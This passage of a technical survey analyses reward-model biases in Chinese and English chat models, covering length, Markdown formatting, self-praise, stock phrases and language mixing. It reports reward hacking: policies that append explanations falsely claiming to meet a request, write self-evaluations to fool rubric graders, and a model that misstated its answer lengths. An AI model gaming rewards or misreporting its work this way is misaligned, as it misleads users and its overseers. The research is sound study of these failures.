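On exact limits, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, 75, while Qwen3-32B averaged 58 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 54. Nearly all models did worse in Chinese, where most tended to write too much. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a possible language-specific bias, but the Chinese and English tasks came from different datasets, and 512 Chinese characters hold only half as much content as 512 English words. A model that wrote the equivalent of 512 English words would produce about 1,000 characters and score only 14 or 15. When the researchers asked models to report the length of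 their answers, GLM-4-9B-Chat gave figures that matched the limit even when its answers did not.

Reward models can have a strong length bias and still fail to identify which answer keeps to a length limit. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models based on Qwen and Llama on pairs of answers. Both answers met the user's request, but only one kept to the word limit. The models chose correctly only about half the time, although their scores rose with length. Training directly on pairs labelled for length quickly improved this result but made the models worse at judging quality. The test set its limits in words, so a Chinese version would have to count characters.

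### Ways to make lengths comparable

The simplest remedy is to analyse each language separately, in whichever unit suits it. This avoids the errors of pooling Chinese and English in one correlation, but it cannot show whether a policy is wordier in one language than in the other. It also leaves less data for each estimate, which is a problem because little public preference data is in Chinese.

Expressing the difference in length between two answers as a percentage removes the unit. An answer of 450 tokens is 12.5% longer than one of 400, and the percentage stays the same if a different tokenizer multiplies both counts by 1.26. But the percentage leaves out the absolute size of the difference. Going from 5 tokens to 10 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000, though a reader would hardly notice the first change. The percentage also varies with the tokenizer if only one of the answers contains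 code or a long English quotation.

Standardizing by language and task compares an answer with others of its kind:

z = (ℓ − μ) / s

An answer's standardized length is z = (ℓ − μ)/s, where ℓ is its length and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of lengths for the same task in the same language. If Chinese travel plans average 800 characters with a standard deviation of 200, a plan of 1,000 characters has a z of 1. An English plan of 500 words also has a z of 1 if the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 100. Separating tasks makes sense because Hou and colleagues attributed differences in reward scores between tasks partly to length. But standardizing hides padding that all the answers share. If every Chinese travel plan ends with a useless summary, a plan of average length still has a z of 0. Recalculating the mean during training would also hide growth in average length, so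 developers would need to keep the SFT model's values as a fixed reference. Each combination of language and task also needs enough answers for a reliable mean.

A fourth method divides Chinese token counts by a ratio from parallel text, such as 1.26 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. This preserves absolute lengths and allows comparison between languages. However, it applies one ratio to every kind of text, and Ren and colleagues' bug reports show how much code can change that ratio. Relative differences lose the least information for preference pairs, which share a prompt and usually a language. A token budget needs an absolute limit, so a limit converted for each language and task suits it better.

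### Published lengths that are hard to interpret

A length may be unclear even when its unit is stated. Hou and colleagues report that the answers in ChatGLM's preference data average 267.7 tokens, but do not separate Chinese from English. If all the answers were in Chinese, that average would be about 415 characters at the rate for Qwen3's tokenizer, but nearly 580 at the rate Ren and colleagues measured for ChatGLM3's tokenizer. LIFEBench's stated range of 16 to 8,192 "words" covers both languages, although the Chinese limits are in characters.

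Token counts from a developer's interface may also include text that is not part of the answer. In a sample record from Qwen Cloud, 245 of the 300 output tokens are reasoning, so the answer has 55.

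## Extra lists, headings and bold text

Formatting inflation is an increase in lists, headings and bold text that does not make answers more useful. In Markdown, a hyphen starts a list item, a number sign starts a heading, and asterisks surround bold text. The reward model's input includes these symbols, while people usually see only the finished layout.

Formatting and length often grow together, but each can raise a score without the other. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that names three benefits of exercise and a numbered list of the same three. The two are about equally long, so length would not explain a much higher score for the list. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of length without formatting, using three plain-text explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to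 a correct sentence and 4.47 to a version that named the wrong physical concept. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

### Four versions of one answer

To separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting, a tester can write the same answer in four versions. Suppose a user asks how to keep bread fresh. The short plain answer recommends a paper bag and freezing whatever won't be eaten in three days. The short Markdown answer uses the same words, split into two bullet points with the key phrases in bold. The two long versions add a useless paragraph on the history of baking, one with formatting and one without. A reward model might score them as follows.

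| Hypothetical scores | Plain text | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Long | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Formatting adds 0.3 points to the short answer and 0.5 to the long one. Padding adds 0.4 points to the plain-text answer and 0.6 to the Markdown one. A tester who compared only the short plain-text answer with the long Markdown one would find a difference of 0.9 points but could not tell how much came from formatting and how much from padding.

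Markup adds tokens, so a small part of the formatting effect comes from length. If 200 tokens of padding raise the score by 0.4 points, 20 tokens of asterisks and hyphens would raise it by about 0.04. The other 0.26 or so of the 0.3 points would come from the formatting itself.

### How reward models learn the habit

Hou and colleagues noted that annotators favour well-structured answers as well as long ones, but they gave no figure for the preference for structure, and their remedy balances only length. After that step, the longer answer wins about half the time, but the answer with more headings may still win most of the time.

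Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the data used to train Skywork, a family of reward models from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, though in some of these cases the list presumably made the answer better.

A reward model can learn a strong preference for formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored a bold answer above the same answer without bold in 57.5% of tests, and an answer with a list above its plain version in 51%. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the rates rose to 88% for bold and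 77.5% for lists. On such pairs, the reward model can lower its loss only by responding to the formatting. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily a reward model learns this preference than of how often it does so by accident.

Policy training then strengthened the preference. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, with DPO. The trained policies used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had never seen a formatted answer in training. The effect was greater when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to label. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy trained this way used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and further rounds increased the formatting.

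### Tests that hold the content fixed

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing scorers. They collected answers from several chat models, including Qwen2 and ChatGLM3, and paired each answer with a copy that had one kind of formatting removed, making 200 pairs for each kind. The table gives the share of pairs in which each scorer preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

| Scorer | Bold text | Lists |
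|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic (generative) | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 90% | 76% |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 96% | 69% |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 78% | 84% |
| ArmoRM (separate scores for several qualities) | 98% | 51% |

The generative scorer had the strongest preferences in the table, so writing a critique before scoring does not necessarily prevent this bias. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. After retraining, its preference for bold text was weaker, but its preference for lists was stronger. A developer who corrects only length bias could likewise make another bias stronger.

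Zhang and colleagues assume that an unbiased scorer would choose the formatted version half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare scorers' choices with people's. They took 100 one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, had a language model rewrite each answer with more structure, and collected three human judgments on each pair. The scorers preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must have preferred most of the structured versions too. For jargon and vague claims, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

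A list can make the same words easier to use, so the human comparison is the better standard, and the win rates in the table overstate the bias, at least for lists. A 99% preference for bold text is harder to defend. Bold helps a reader find the important phrase in a long answer, but it can hardly improve nearly every answer.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that a Skywork reward model penalised formatting and ArmoRM rewarded it, each by almost a full standard deviation. The test used only two pairs, which Nadaf warns is too few for firm conclusions.

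### RM-Bench and its three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues asked whether style can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect answers to prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. For the chat prompts, the researchers got it to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. GPT-4o normally writes long answers with Markdown. The researchers had it strip the Markdown to make a long plain version, then summarise that to make a short one.

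So each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, which form nine pairs. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairs where both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" accuracy covers the three where the incorrect answer does. Guessing would score 50% on each. A scorer that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard pairs, so the gap between the two is a rough measure of style's influence.

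| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 31.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 40.3 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |

The reward model built on Qwen2 picked the wrong answer in almost two-thirds of the Hard pairs. But the Hard results combine the effects of length and formatting. RM-Bench has no short Markdown version, and two of the three Hard pairs set a short correct answer against a long incorrect one. The third sets a long plain answer against an even longer Markdown one. Only the code comparison comes close to isolating formatting, because there the Markdown answer is just 5% longer in tokens. It is 44% longer for mathematics and two and a half times as long for safety. Asterisks alone could not account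 for differences that large, so GPT-4o probably removed some of the text along with the markup.

The benchmark seems to predict how a reward model will affect a policy. Among four reward models, those with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose benchmark results depended less on length and Markdown. However, four models is a small sample, and they all came from one series.

Newer reward models do better on RM-Bench but still show the preference. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% on Hard pairs for a small Skywork model based on Qwen3 and 58% for InternLM2-7B. The InternLM2-7B figure is well above the 45% in the original results, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. The second test in *BiasReducer* uses Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much Markdown. The Skywork model matched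 the voters' choice only 23% of the time, and InternLM2-7B 51%. This test is harsh because its pairs were chosen by how people voted, so a model that reasonably favours fuller answers would also lose points. It also doesn't separate length from formatting.

### Removing formatting from the reward

One remedy adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) count the headings, list items and bold phrases in each answer, then subtract from its score the estimated average for answers with a similar count. Suppose answers with about six such features average 1.4 and answers with none average 0.9. A formatted answer that scored 1.6 then drops to 0.2, while a plain one that scored 1.3 drops to 0.4 and ranks higher.

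Across 33 reward models, this correction raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard English test of reward models, by 1.86 points. Correcting for length by the same method added 2.93 points, and correcting for both added 2.58. Huang and colleagues conclude that length bias is probably more widespread than formatting bias. The benchmark may explain part of the difference. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, which favours a length correction, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its pairs compare an answer with bold text to one without. Longer answers also tend to have more formatting, so correcting for one partly corrects for the other, which may be why the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

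The method assumes that quality is unrelated to the amount of formatting. This may be roughly true over a broad mix of prompts, but in a set of requests for instructions, answers with numbered steps may score higher because they are better. Subtracting the average would then penalise good answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for length and add a setting that weakens or strengthens the correction.

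Zhang and colleagues instead changed the training so that the reward model, like Odin, learns separate scores for quality and formatting. Training penalizes the quality score for rising with the number of bold phrases or list items. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed the preference just as well, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat prompts dropped from 71% to 64%.

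Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to reduce such biases without naming them in advance. Their reward is a sum over many learned factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Here θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and Φ_k is that factor's weight, which is the same for every answer. Neither can be negative, and training favours solutions in which most values are close to zero. This is meant to take weight away from factors tied to surface features.

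On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123 for the new model. Accuracy on those pairs rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to 36.3%, still far below guessing. On Easy pairs it rose by 6.5 points, so the gap between Easy and Hard widened from 42.8 to 46.6 points. If the only change had been less reliance on style, the gap should have narrowed. Most of the improvement was in the safety portion, which suggests the new model mainly became better at recognising harmful answers.

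Duan and colleagues give no separate result for formatting. However, they had GPT-5 describe what the factors respond to, and it linked factor 491 to step-by-step, list-like guidance. They cite this factor among those that widen the lead of preferred answers. The model therefore still rewards something close to list formatting, though some of that reward may be for clear instructions.

### When structure helps and when it harms

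Numbered steps help someone following a recipe or installing software, because the reader can look away and find their place again. A table suits a comparison of three phones by price, weight and battery life. In both cases, the layout reflects a structure the content already has.

Prose is better when the connections between points matter. "Take the early train unless it is raining, because the platform has no roof" loses its logic when a list splits the train, the weather and the platform into separate items. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise warn that a preference for lists can produce formulaic answers and weaken arguments that need prose. Short stories also work poorly as bullet points, and replies to casual remarks rarely need headings. If a user writes that their grandmother has died, a reply with the bold title "Coping strategies" and five bullet points may seem cold even if the advice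 is sound.

A test made up only of factual questions would miss these failures, so the test should include several types of request. People should compare the same four versions that the reward model scores, and they should see the formatting rendered, as users do. If people prefer bullet points for recipes but not for condolences, a reward model that scores bullet points higher for both is biased only for condolences.

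### Formatting in Chinese answers

The controlled tests described here are largely in English. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected English questions, and the prompts in RM-Bench come from English benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from Chatbot Arena and did not separate the results by language. The tests cover reward models from Chinese developers, but they don't show how strongly those models favour formatting in Chinese. Since Markdown uses the same symbols in both languages, a preference learned from English pairs could easily carry over.

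Measuring this formatting in Chinese text would require some changes to the usual counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts double asterisks for bold text and the character "!" for exclamation marks. Chinese text normally uses the wider "！", which a program that looks for the English character would miss. Chinese writers also number points with 一、二、三、 and put headings in brackets such as 【注意】 ("note"). Neither is Markdown, so a policy could add both without raising its Markdown count.

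Counts per character are biased in the other direction. Chinese text uses fewer characters, so four headings in both versions of an answer would make the Chinese one look much more heavily formatted. Counting headings and list items per answer avoids this when the two versions have the same content. For a bilingual test, a translator could put all four versions of an answer into the other language without changing the layout, and the tester could then compare how many points the formatting adds in each language.

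## Self-praise, stock phrases and answer templates in Chinese

Chat models can pad an answer with words as well as with markup. Over-explanation is text a model adds to explain why its answer is good or meets the request. An answer template is a fixed structure or set of phrases that recurs across unrelated prompts.

Some explanations are useful, such as a note that one character in a tea shop slogan puns on the shop's name, which the user might have missed. A closing line like 简洁有力,完全符合您的要求 ("concise and powerful, fully meeting your requirements") adds nothing, because the user can judge that by reading the slogan.

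A template is harder to spot, because any single use of it may look fine. These are common in Chinese answers:

| Template | Meaning | Useful for | Padding in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 首先……其次……最后…… | "First … next … finally …" | Steps that must happen in order | Points that could come in any order |
| 综上所述 | "In summary" | The end of a long analysis | An answer of four sentences |
| 总分总 | General, specific, general: state the point, develop it, state it again | An essay | A reply to a simple question |
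| 如果需要,我可以继续…… | "If you need, I can go on to …" | A task with an obvious next step | Nearly everything else |

If a user asks whether tomatoes belong in the fridge, a 总分总 answer might begin by saying that it depends on ripeness, give three reasons marked 首先, 其次 and 最后, and then repeat the opening sentence after 综上所述. The answer may be entirely correct, but the user has to read its main point twice.

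### Two reward models for Chinese writing

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind Alibaba's AI assistant Quark, is the most detailed public study of over-explanation in Chinese. It describes policies trained with reinforcement learning that add long explanations of how well they have met a request to the end of their responses, even when they have not met it. The team compared a scalar reward model with a generative one, using mainly Chinese data.

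The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 private preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. To train the generative model, the team scored the writing pairs with the scalar model and kept about 10,000 in which the answer annotators preferred scored high and well above the other. The generative model was therefore trained only on pairs that the scalar model already ranked the same way as the annotators.

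The generative model takes two answers together and writes criteria suited to the request. It compares the answers on these and some general criteria, then gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. One general criterion, relevance, allows 9 or 10 points for a tightly focused answer and 6 to 8 for one with some unnecessary information. The instructions therefore provide an explicit basis for giving a lower score to an answer with self-praise added.

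Training began with 1,000 pairs, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged in both orders because it tended to favour whichever answer came first. The team kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the annotators both times and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base on Claude's critiques. They then trained the model with GRPO. The reward was 1 if the model scored the preferred answer at least two points higher, proportionally less if the lead was smaller, and −1 if it scored that answer lower. The team discarded prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong, and stopped early because these made up more than 95% of the total by the late stages.

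| Agreement with preference labels | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday copywriting | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark's scalar model | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Quark's generative model | 57.5% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

The first two columns show results on Chinese test sets of 1,036 and 831 examples. Skywork's model scores 94.3% on RewardBench, an English benchmark, but does little better than guessing on Chinese creative writing, so a high RewardBench score does not reliably predict accuracy on this task. Taking a majority vote over eight critiques raised the generative model's accuracy on creative writing to 59.2%, still well below the scalar model's.

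### Policy training and answer length

The team trained two policies from Qwen3-32B-Base without supervised fine-tuning. One used the scalar reward model and GRPO. The other, Writing-Zero, used the generative reward model and a new algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO).

In BRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picks one at random as a reference. The generative model compares the answers with this reference, and those that beat it receive +1 and the rest −1. The algorithm skips the prompt if the results are too one-sided. For example, it skips a prompt with 13 wins and 3 losses in a group of 16, because the average score is 10/16, which exceeds the limit of 0.6. Jia and colleagues added this filter partly because a reference might contain a superficial feature that the generative model gives too much weight.

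They then measured answers on an internal creative writing test.

| Model | Mean answer length | Mean length of explanation | Explanation as a share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward, GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Generative reward, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Quark's SFT model | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

Jia and colleagues give no unit for these lengths, but the percentages are the same in any unit, provided it is used throughout. The first policy's answers are 580 units longer than Writing-Zero's, and explanation accounts for 359 of those, or 62%. The rest is extra length in the answer itself. The comparison is less reliable because the team do not explain how they separated explanation from answer, and because they report that the scalar run degenerated into largely unreadable text, which may have affected its average length. The SFT model is also only a rough benchmark,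 because neither policy started from it.

The team trained a second pair of policies from the SFT model, again one with a scalar reward model and one with a generative reward model, and published some of their Chinese answers. One prompt asks for a message to a friend after a breakup, using food as a metaphor. The policy trained with the scalar model put the heading 高情商安慰信息 ("emotionally intelligent message of comfort") above its message and added an analysis of the metaphors and their intended effect below it. The user would have to delete the heading and the analysis before sending the message. The policy trained with the generative model wrote only the message.

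The generative reward did not completely remove the habit. When another user asked for a farewell card for a cat of fifteen years, the scalar-trained policy wrote four versions and a four-point 设计思路解析 ("analysis of the design rationale"). The policy trained with the generative reward wrote a single card, but its design rationale had five points.

### The human comparisons

People compared answers from the second pair of policies on 166 prompts. They rated Writing-R1, the policy trained with the generative reward, better than the SFT model in 47 cases, about the same in 106 and worse in 13. They rated it better than the scalar-trained policy in 28, about the same in 120 and worse in 18.

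The first result is clear, but the second is weak because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five if evaluators had no preference. The team did not report human comparisons of the two policies trained without SFT, whose explanations differ greatly in length. The evidence for the quality of those policies comes from a separate reward model, which the team found to agree closely with human evaluation. Writing-Zero scored 3.84 on that model and the scalar-trained policy scored 2.83, but the scalar-trained policy ranked higher on a public writing benchmark.

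### How a less accurate scorer can train a better policy

The scalar model agreed with preference labels more often, yet the policy trained with it praised itself more and had a lower quality score. One possible explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, whether or not a policy can exploit them. A small but consistent bias towards self-praise, like the one towards closing offers of help in the earlier example, barely lowers accuracy, but a policy can use it to raise its reward in every answer. Errors with no pattern may lower accuracy more, but they push the policy in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel out.

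The test labels may also favour the scalar model. If Quark's annotators tended to prefer answers with a confident explanation, a model trained on 200,000 of their choices would learn that preference and score higher on the test because of it. The generative model was trained on far fewer choices and was given written instructions to mark down unnecessary text. Jia and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the smaller dataset.

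The algorithms may also account for some of the difference. Under GRPO, a single answer that scores far above 15 equal ones receives an adjusted reward of √15, or about 3.9. If an appended explanation causes that higher score, one update strongly reinforces it. Under BRPO, no answer can receive more than 1. The experiment changed the scorer and the algorithm together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A third run could separate their effects by using BRPO with the scalar model, giving +1 to each answer that scores higher than the reference.

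### Moonshot's rules against praise and self-justification

Moonshot instead wrote explicit rules. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model of that name ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs. The model applies general rubrics, rubrics written by people for particular tasks, and two "prescriptive" rules intended to eliminate reward hacking.

The rule on initial praise forbids an answer from opening with a compliment to the user or the question. In Chinese this would rule out 这个问题问得很好 ("that's a great question"). The rule on explicit justification forbids explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. An answer can still describe its content, as in 方案一较正式,方案二较口语化 ("option one is more formal, option two more conversational"), which helps the user choose. But 以上方案完全满足您的需求 ("the plan above fully meets your needs") breaks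 the rule. Quark's design rationales often mix description with justification, so a grader would have to check them sentence by sentence.

Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory. Otherwise, the grading model may weigh it against its own judgment, so an answer that breaks a rule can still win the comparison. For prompts with detailed instructions, the developers added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. They also kept updating the model's grading during training. The report gives no rates of opening praise or self-justification before and after these measures, so their effect is unknown.

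The paper acknowledges side effects. The rules also discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the general rubrics favour a single clear recommendation, so the model may sound more certain than it should when a question is ambiguous. This is a drawback because, although praise and doubt are both comments on the answer, a warning that a medicine's dosage may have changed could affect what the user does next.

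### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

Moonshot's two rules penalise an answer for including something, whereas most rubrics reward inclusion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature made up 90.2% of the total weight, while items that require the grader to verify a claim or that forbid something made up 8.6%.

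This imbalance favours templates. A response can easily satisfy "has a clear structure" by using 首先, 其次 and 最后, and "ends with a summary" by using 综上所述. Writing a criterion against every needless phrase would be much harder. Over-explanation can also earn credit if a grader accepts a claim that the plan fits the budget as evidence that it does. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool rubric graders.

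In their own experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science prompts. Even with a strong grader, the model improved mainly on what the medical rubrics listed. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who didn't see it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

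*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up points for separate criteria, which lets an answer make up for missing the key advice with several easy items. When the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They also grouped the same criteria and required an answer to meet every one in a group, which recovered a third of the appropriateness lost through training. The problem went beyond length, since shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of that loss.

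On writing tasks, however, two judges working without a rubric preferred the rubric-trained model almost every time. Rubrics may do less damage where no single piece of advice is critical. The judges may also like polished, formulaic prose, and tests of one Chinese construction give some reason to suspect this.

### Counting stock phrases

Chinese internet users often point to the construction 不是X,而是Y ("not X, but Y") as a sign of machine writing. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted how often it appeared in 5,285 answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts from five commercial models, including DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) counted other features in 24 essays by small models and 86 essays from the gaokao, China's college entrance examination.

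| Feature | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 不是X,而是Y, per 10,000 Chinese characters | 2.38 to 8.68 | 0.94 |
| 不仅……更…… ("not only … but even more …"), per 1,000 words | 3.24 | 0.12 |
| Formal written connectives, per 1,000 characters | 7.90 | 3.21 |

At the highest rate, 不是X,而是Y appears about once every 1,150 characters, compared with once every 10,600 in the human text. However, the people were answering different prompts, and Qian's sample is small and covers only essays. Qian also names "in summary" endings as typical of machine writing but gives no count for them. An earlier comparison suggests that the differences vary by period or type of text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comparative Study of Language between Artificial Intelligence and Human* that ChatGPT's Chinese answers differed from people's mainly in basic descriptive features and in how common and varied the words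 were, rather than in cohesion.

A common phrase can still be useful. If a user has upgraded a processor without seeing an improvement, "the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" corrects a likely mistake. Peng and colleagues examined 307 uses of "not X but Y" by models in context and classed 52.8% as correct but unneeded, usually because nobody had suggested X or because it had already been ruled out in the answer. The share was 33.3% in 33 human uses.

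They also tested whether scorers favour the construction. When the contrast was unneeded, the reward models FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias preferred 不是X,而是Y to the reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of non-tied comparisons, while InternLM2's reward model preferred the reordered version. Both versions contain the contrast, so this test shows a preference for word order but not whether a policy could gain points by adding the contrast. To test that, they deleted X and had LLM judges compare the versions with and without it. When the context didn't call for the contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still leaned towards keeping it, with an average preference of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. GPT-6.1-sol was nearly neutral at 0.52. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the contrast was needed.

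### Pretraining text, imitation and reward

Stock phrases could come from the pretraining text, where schoolbook essays and official prose contain plenty of 总分总 and 综上所述. Qian favours a similar explanation, the mix of registers in the training text, after three attempts to make a small model's prose more natural with information about speech all failed. But those failures are evidence only against that remedy. The models also used more than twice as many formal connectives as the exam essays, so copying that kind of writing would not fully explain the rate.

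Preference training can reduce a habit whatever its source. Qian trained the small model on a GLM judge's choices, and the measured stock frames disappeared in the final version. But in an intermediate version, the median answer shrank to 75 characters when the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the training pairs.

Models can also pick up stock phrases by imitating other models, because developers often use existing models to write examples for supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot, for instance, generated candidate answers for Kimi K2 with its predecessor and other in-house models. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, 不是X,而是Y became more common after supervised fine-tuning. Imitation would explain the increase, but so would examples written by people who liked the phrase.

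The same study offers some evidence that reward encourages the construction. It became more common again after DPO in both model families with a DPO version. In two public preference datasets, the share of answers containing it was 14.7% and 26.5% higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones. But in ten of the twelve open models, its rate per character was lower than in human writing and less than half the lowest rate among the commercial models. Peng and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their comparisons which training stage or data caused the increase.

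There is less evidence on the best-known Chinese stock phrase, 我会稳稳地接住你 ("I will catch you steadily"), because the reports give examples rather than measured rates. WIRED's *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US* (May 2026) reported that ChatGPT often says it to Chinese users, even in reply to a mathematics problem. Machine Heart's *Why ChatGPT Repeats 'I'll Steadily Catch You'* collects complaints from users, including one who had asked for help with a product document, and notes that other models, such as Claude, also use the phrase. Index.vn's *ChatGPT's "I will catch you" line unsettles millions of Chinese users* summarises two explanations from WIRED: the phrase may be a clumsy translation of "I've got you", or it may come from the language of therapy, which has become popular in China. Either could put the phrase into training text, and it could then spread between models through imitation.

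Reward could still spread such a phrase, because a reward model normally scores one answer at a time. A comforting sentence may deserve a high score in a single conversation, and the score doesn't reflect the thousands of other conversations in which the policy used it. In Futurism's account of the WIRED report, Wilkins quotes someone making a similar point, that developers cannot easily express that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it produced 我会稳稳地接住你.

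The evidence is stronger in an English case. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports OpenAI's finding that a reward used to train this personality scored answers with such creatures above otherwise similar answers. The company warned that later training can spread a rewarded habit when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

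Among the Chinese habits, Quark's appended explanations have the strongest evidence linking them to reward. Two policies with the same starting model ended up with very different amounts of them, but the algorithm also differed, which leaves some doubt. No comparable evidence links reward to 首先/其次/最后, 综上所述 or 我会稳稳地接住你. A developer with access to the training data could look for such evidence by scoring otherwise identical Chinese answers with and without each phrase, and by counting the phrase in the pretraining text, in the SFT examples and in the policy's answers over the course of reward training.

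## Mixed-language and wrong-language answers

Language mixing means switching between Chinese and English when the user did not ask for it and the content does not need it. It can appear in an answer or in the reasoning before it. A model may also answer entirely in the wrong language, which can make even a correct answer useless.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks in Chinese how to load a data file.

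| Case | Example | Who has reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed term | 用 Python 读取 CSV 文件 ("read the CSV file with Python") | Nobody, because Chinese programmers write this way |
| Mixing in the answer | 建议您先 check 一下 file 的格式 ("you should first check the file's format") | Most readers, especially those with little English |
| Wrong language | A full reply in English | The user, who may not be able to read it |
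| Mixed reasoning | Chinese and English steps, then an answer in Chinese | Anyone who reads or checks the reasoning |

Whether a borrowed term counts as mixing depends on the reader. Some people in Chinese offices say "check 一下" and may not mind reading it, but a school pupil may know a theorem only by its Chinese name. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, describe a model that reasons in Chinese, uses "a Pythagorean identity" and leaves the name in English. Their program for detecting switches skips formulas, single letters and function names such as "sin", but they count technical terms like this one as mixing.

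An English reply to a Chinese question is correct if the user asked for, say, a cover letter in English. A check that only compares the languages of the question and answer would wrongly penalise it.

### How a bilingual reward model could favour the fault

Uneven training data could cause the problem. Suppose the chat model that wrote the most accurate technical answers in the preference data also used the most English terms. Annotators who cared only about accuracy would then often choose answers containing English, and the reward model could learn to reward the English itself.

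A second cause may be that Chinese and English scores are not comparable, since training seldom compares answers in different languages. If one language scores higher overall, GRPO cancels the difference when every answer in a group is in the same language, but not when some answers switch languages.

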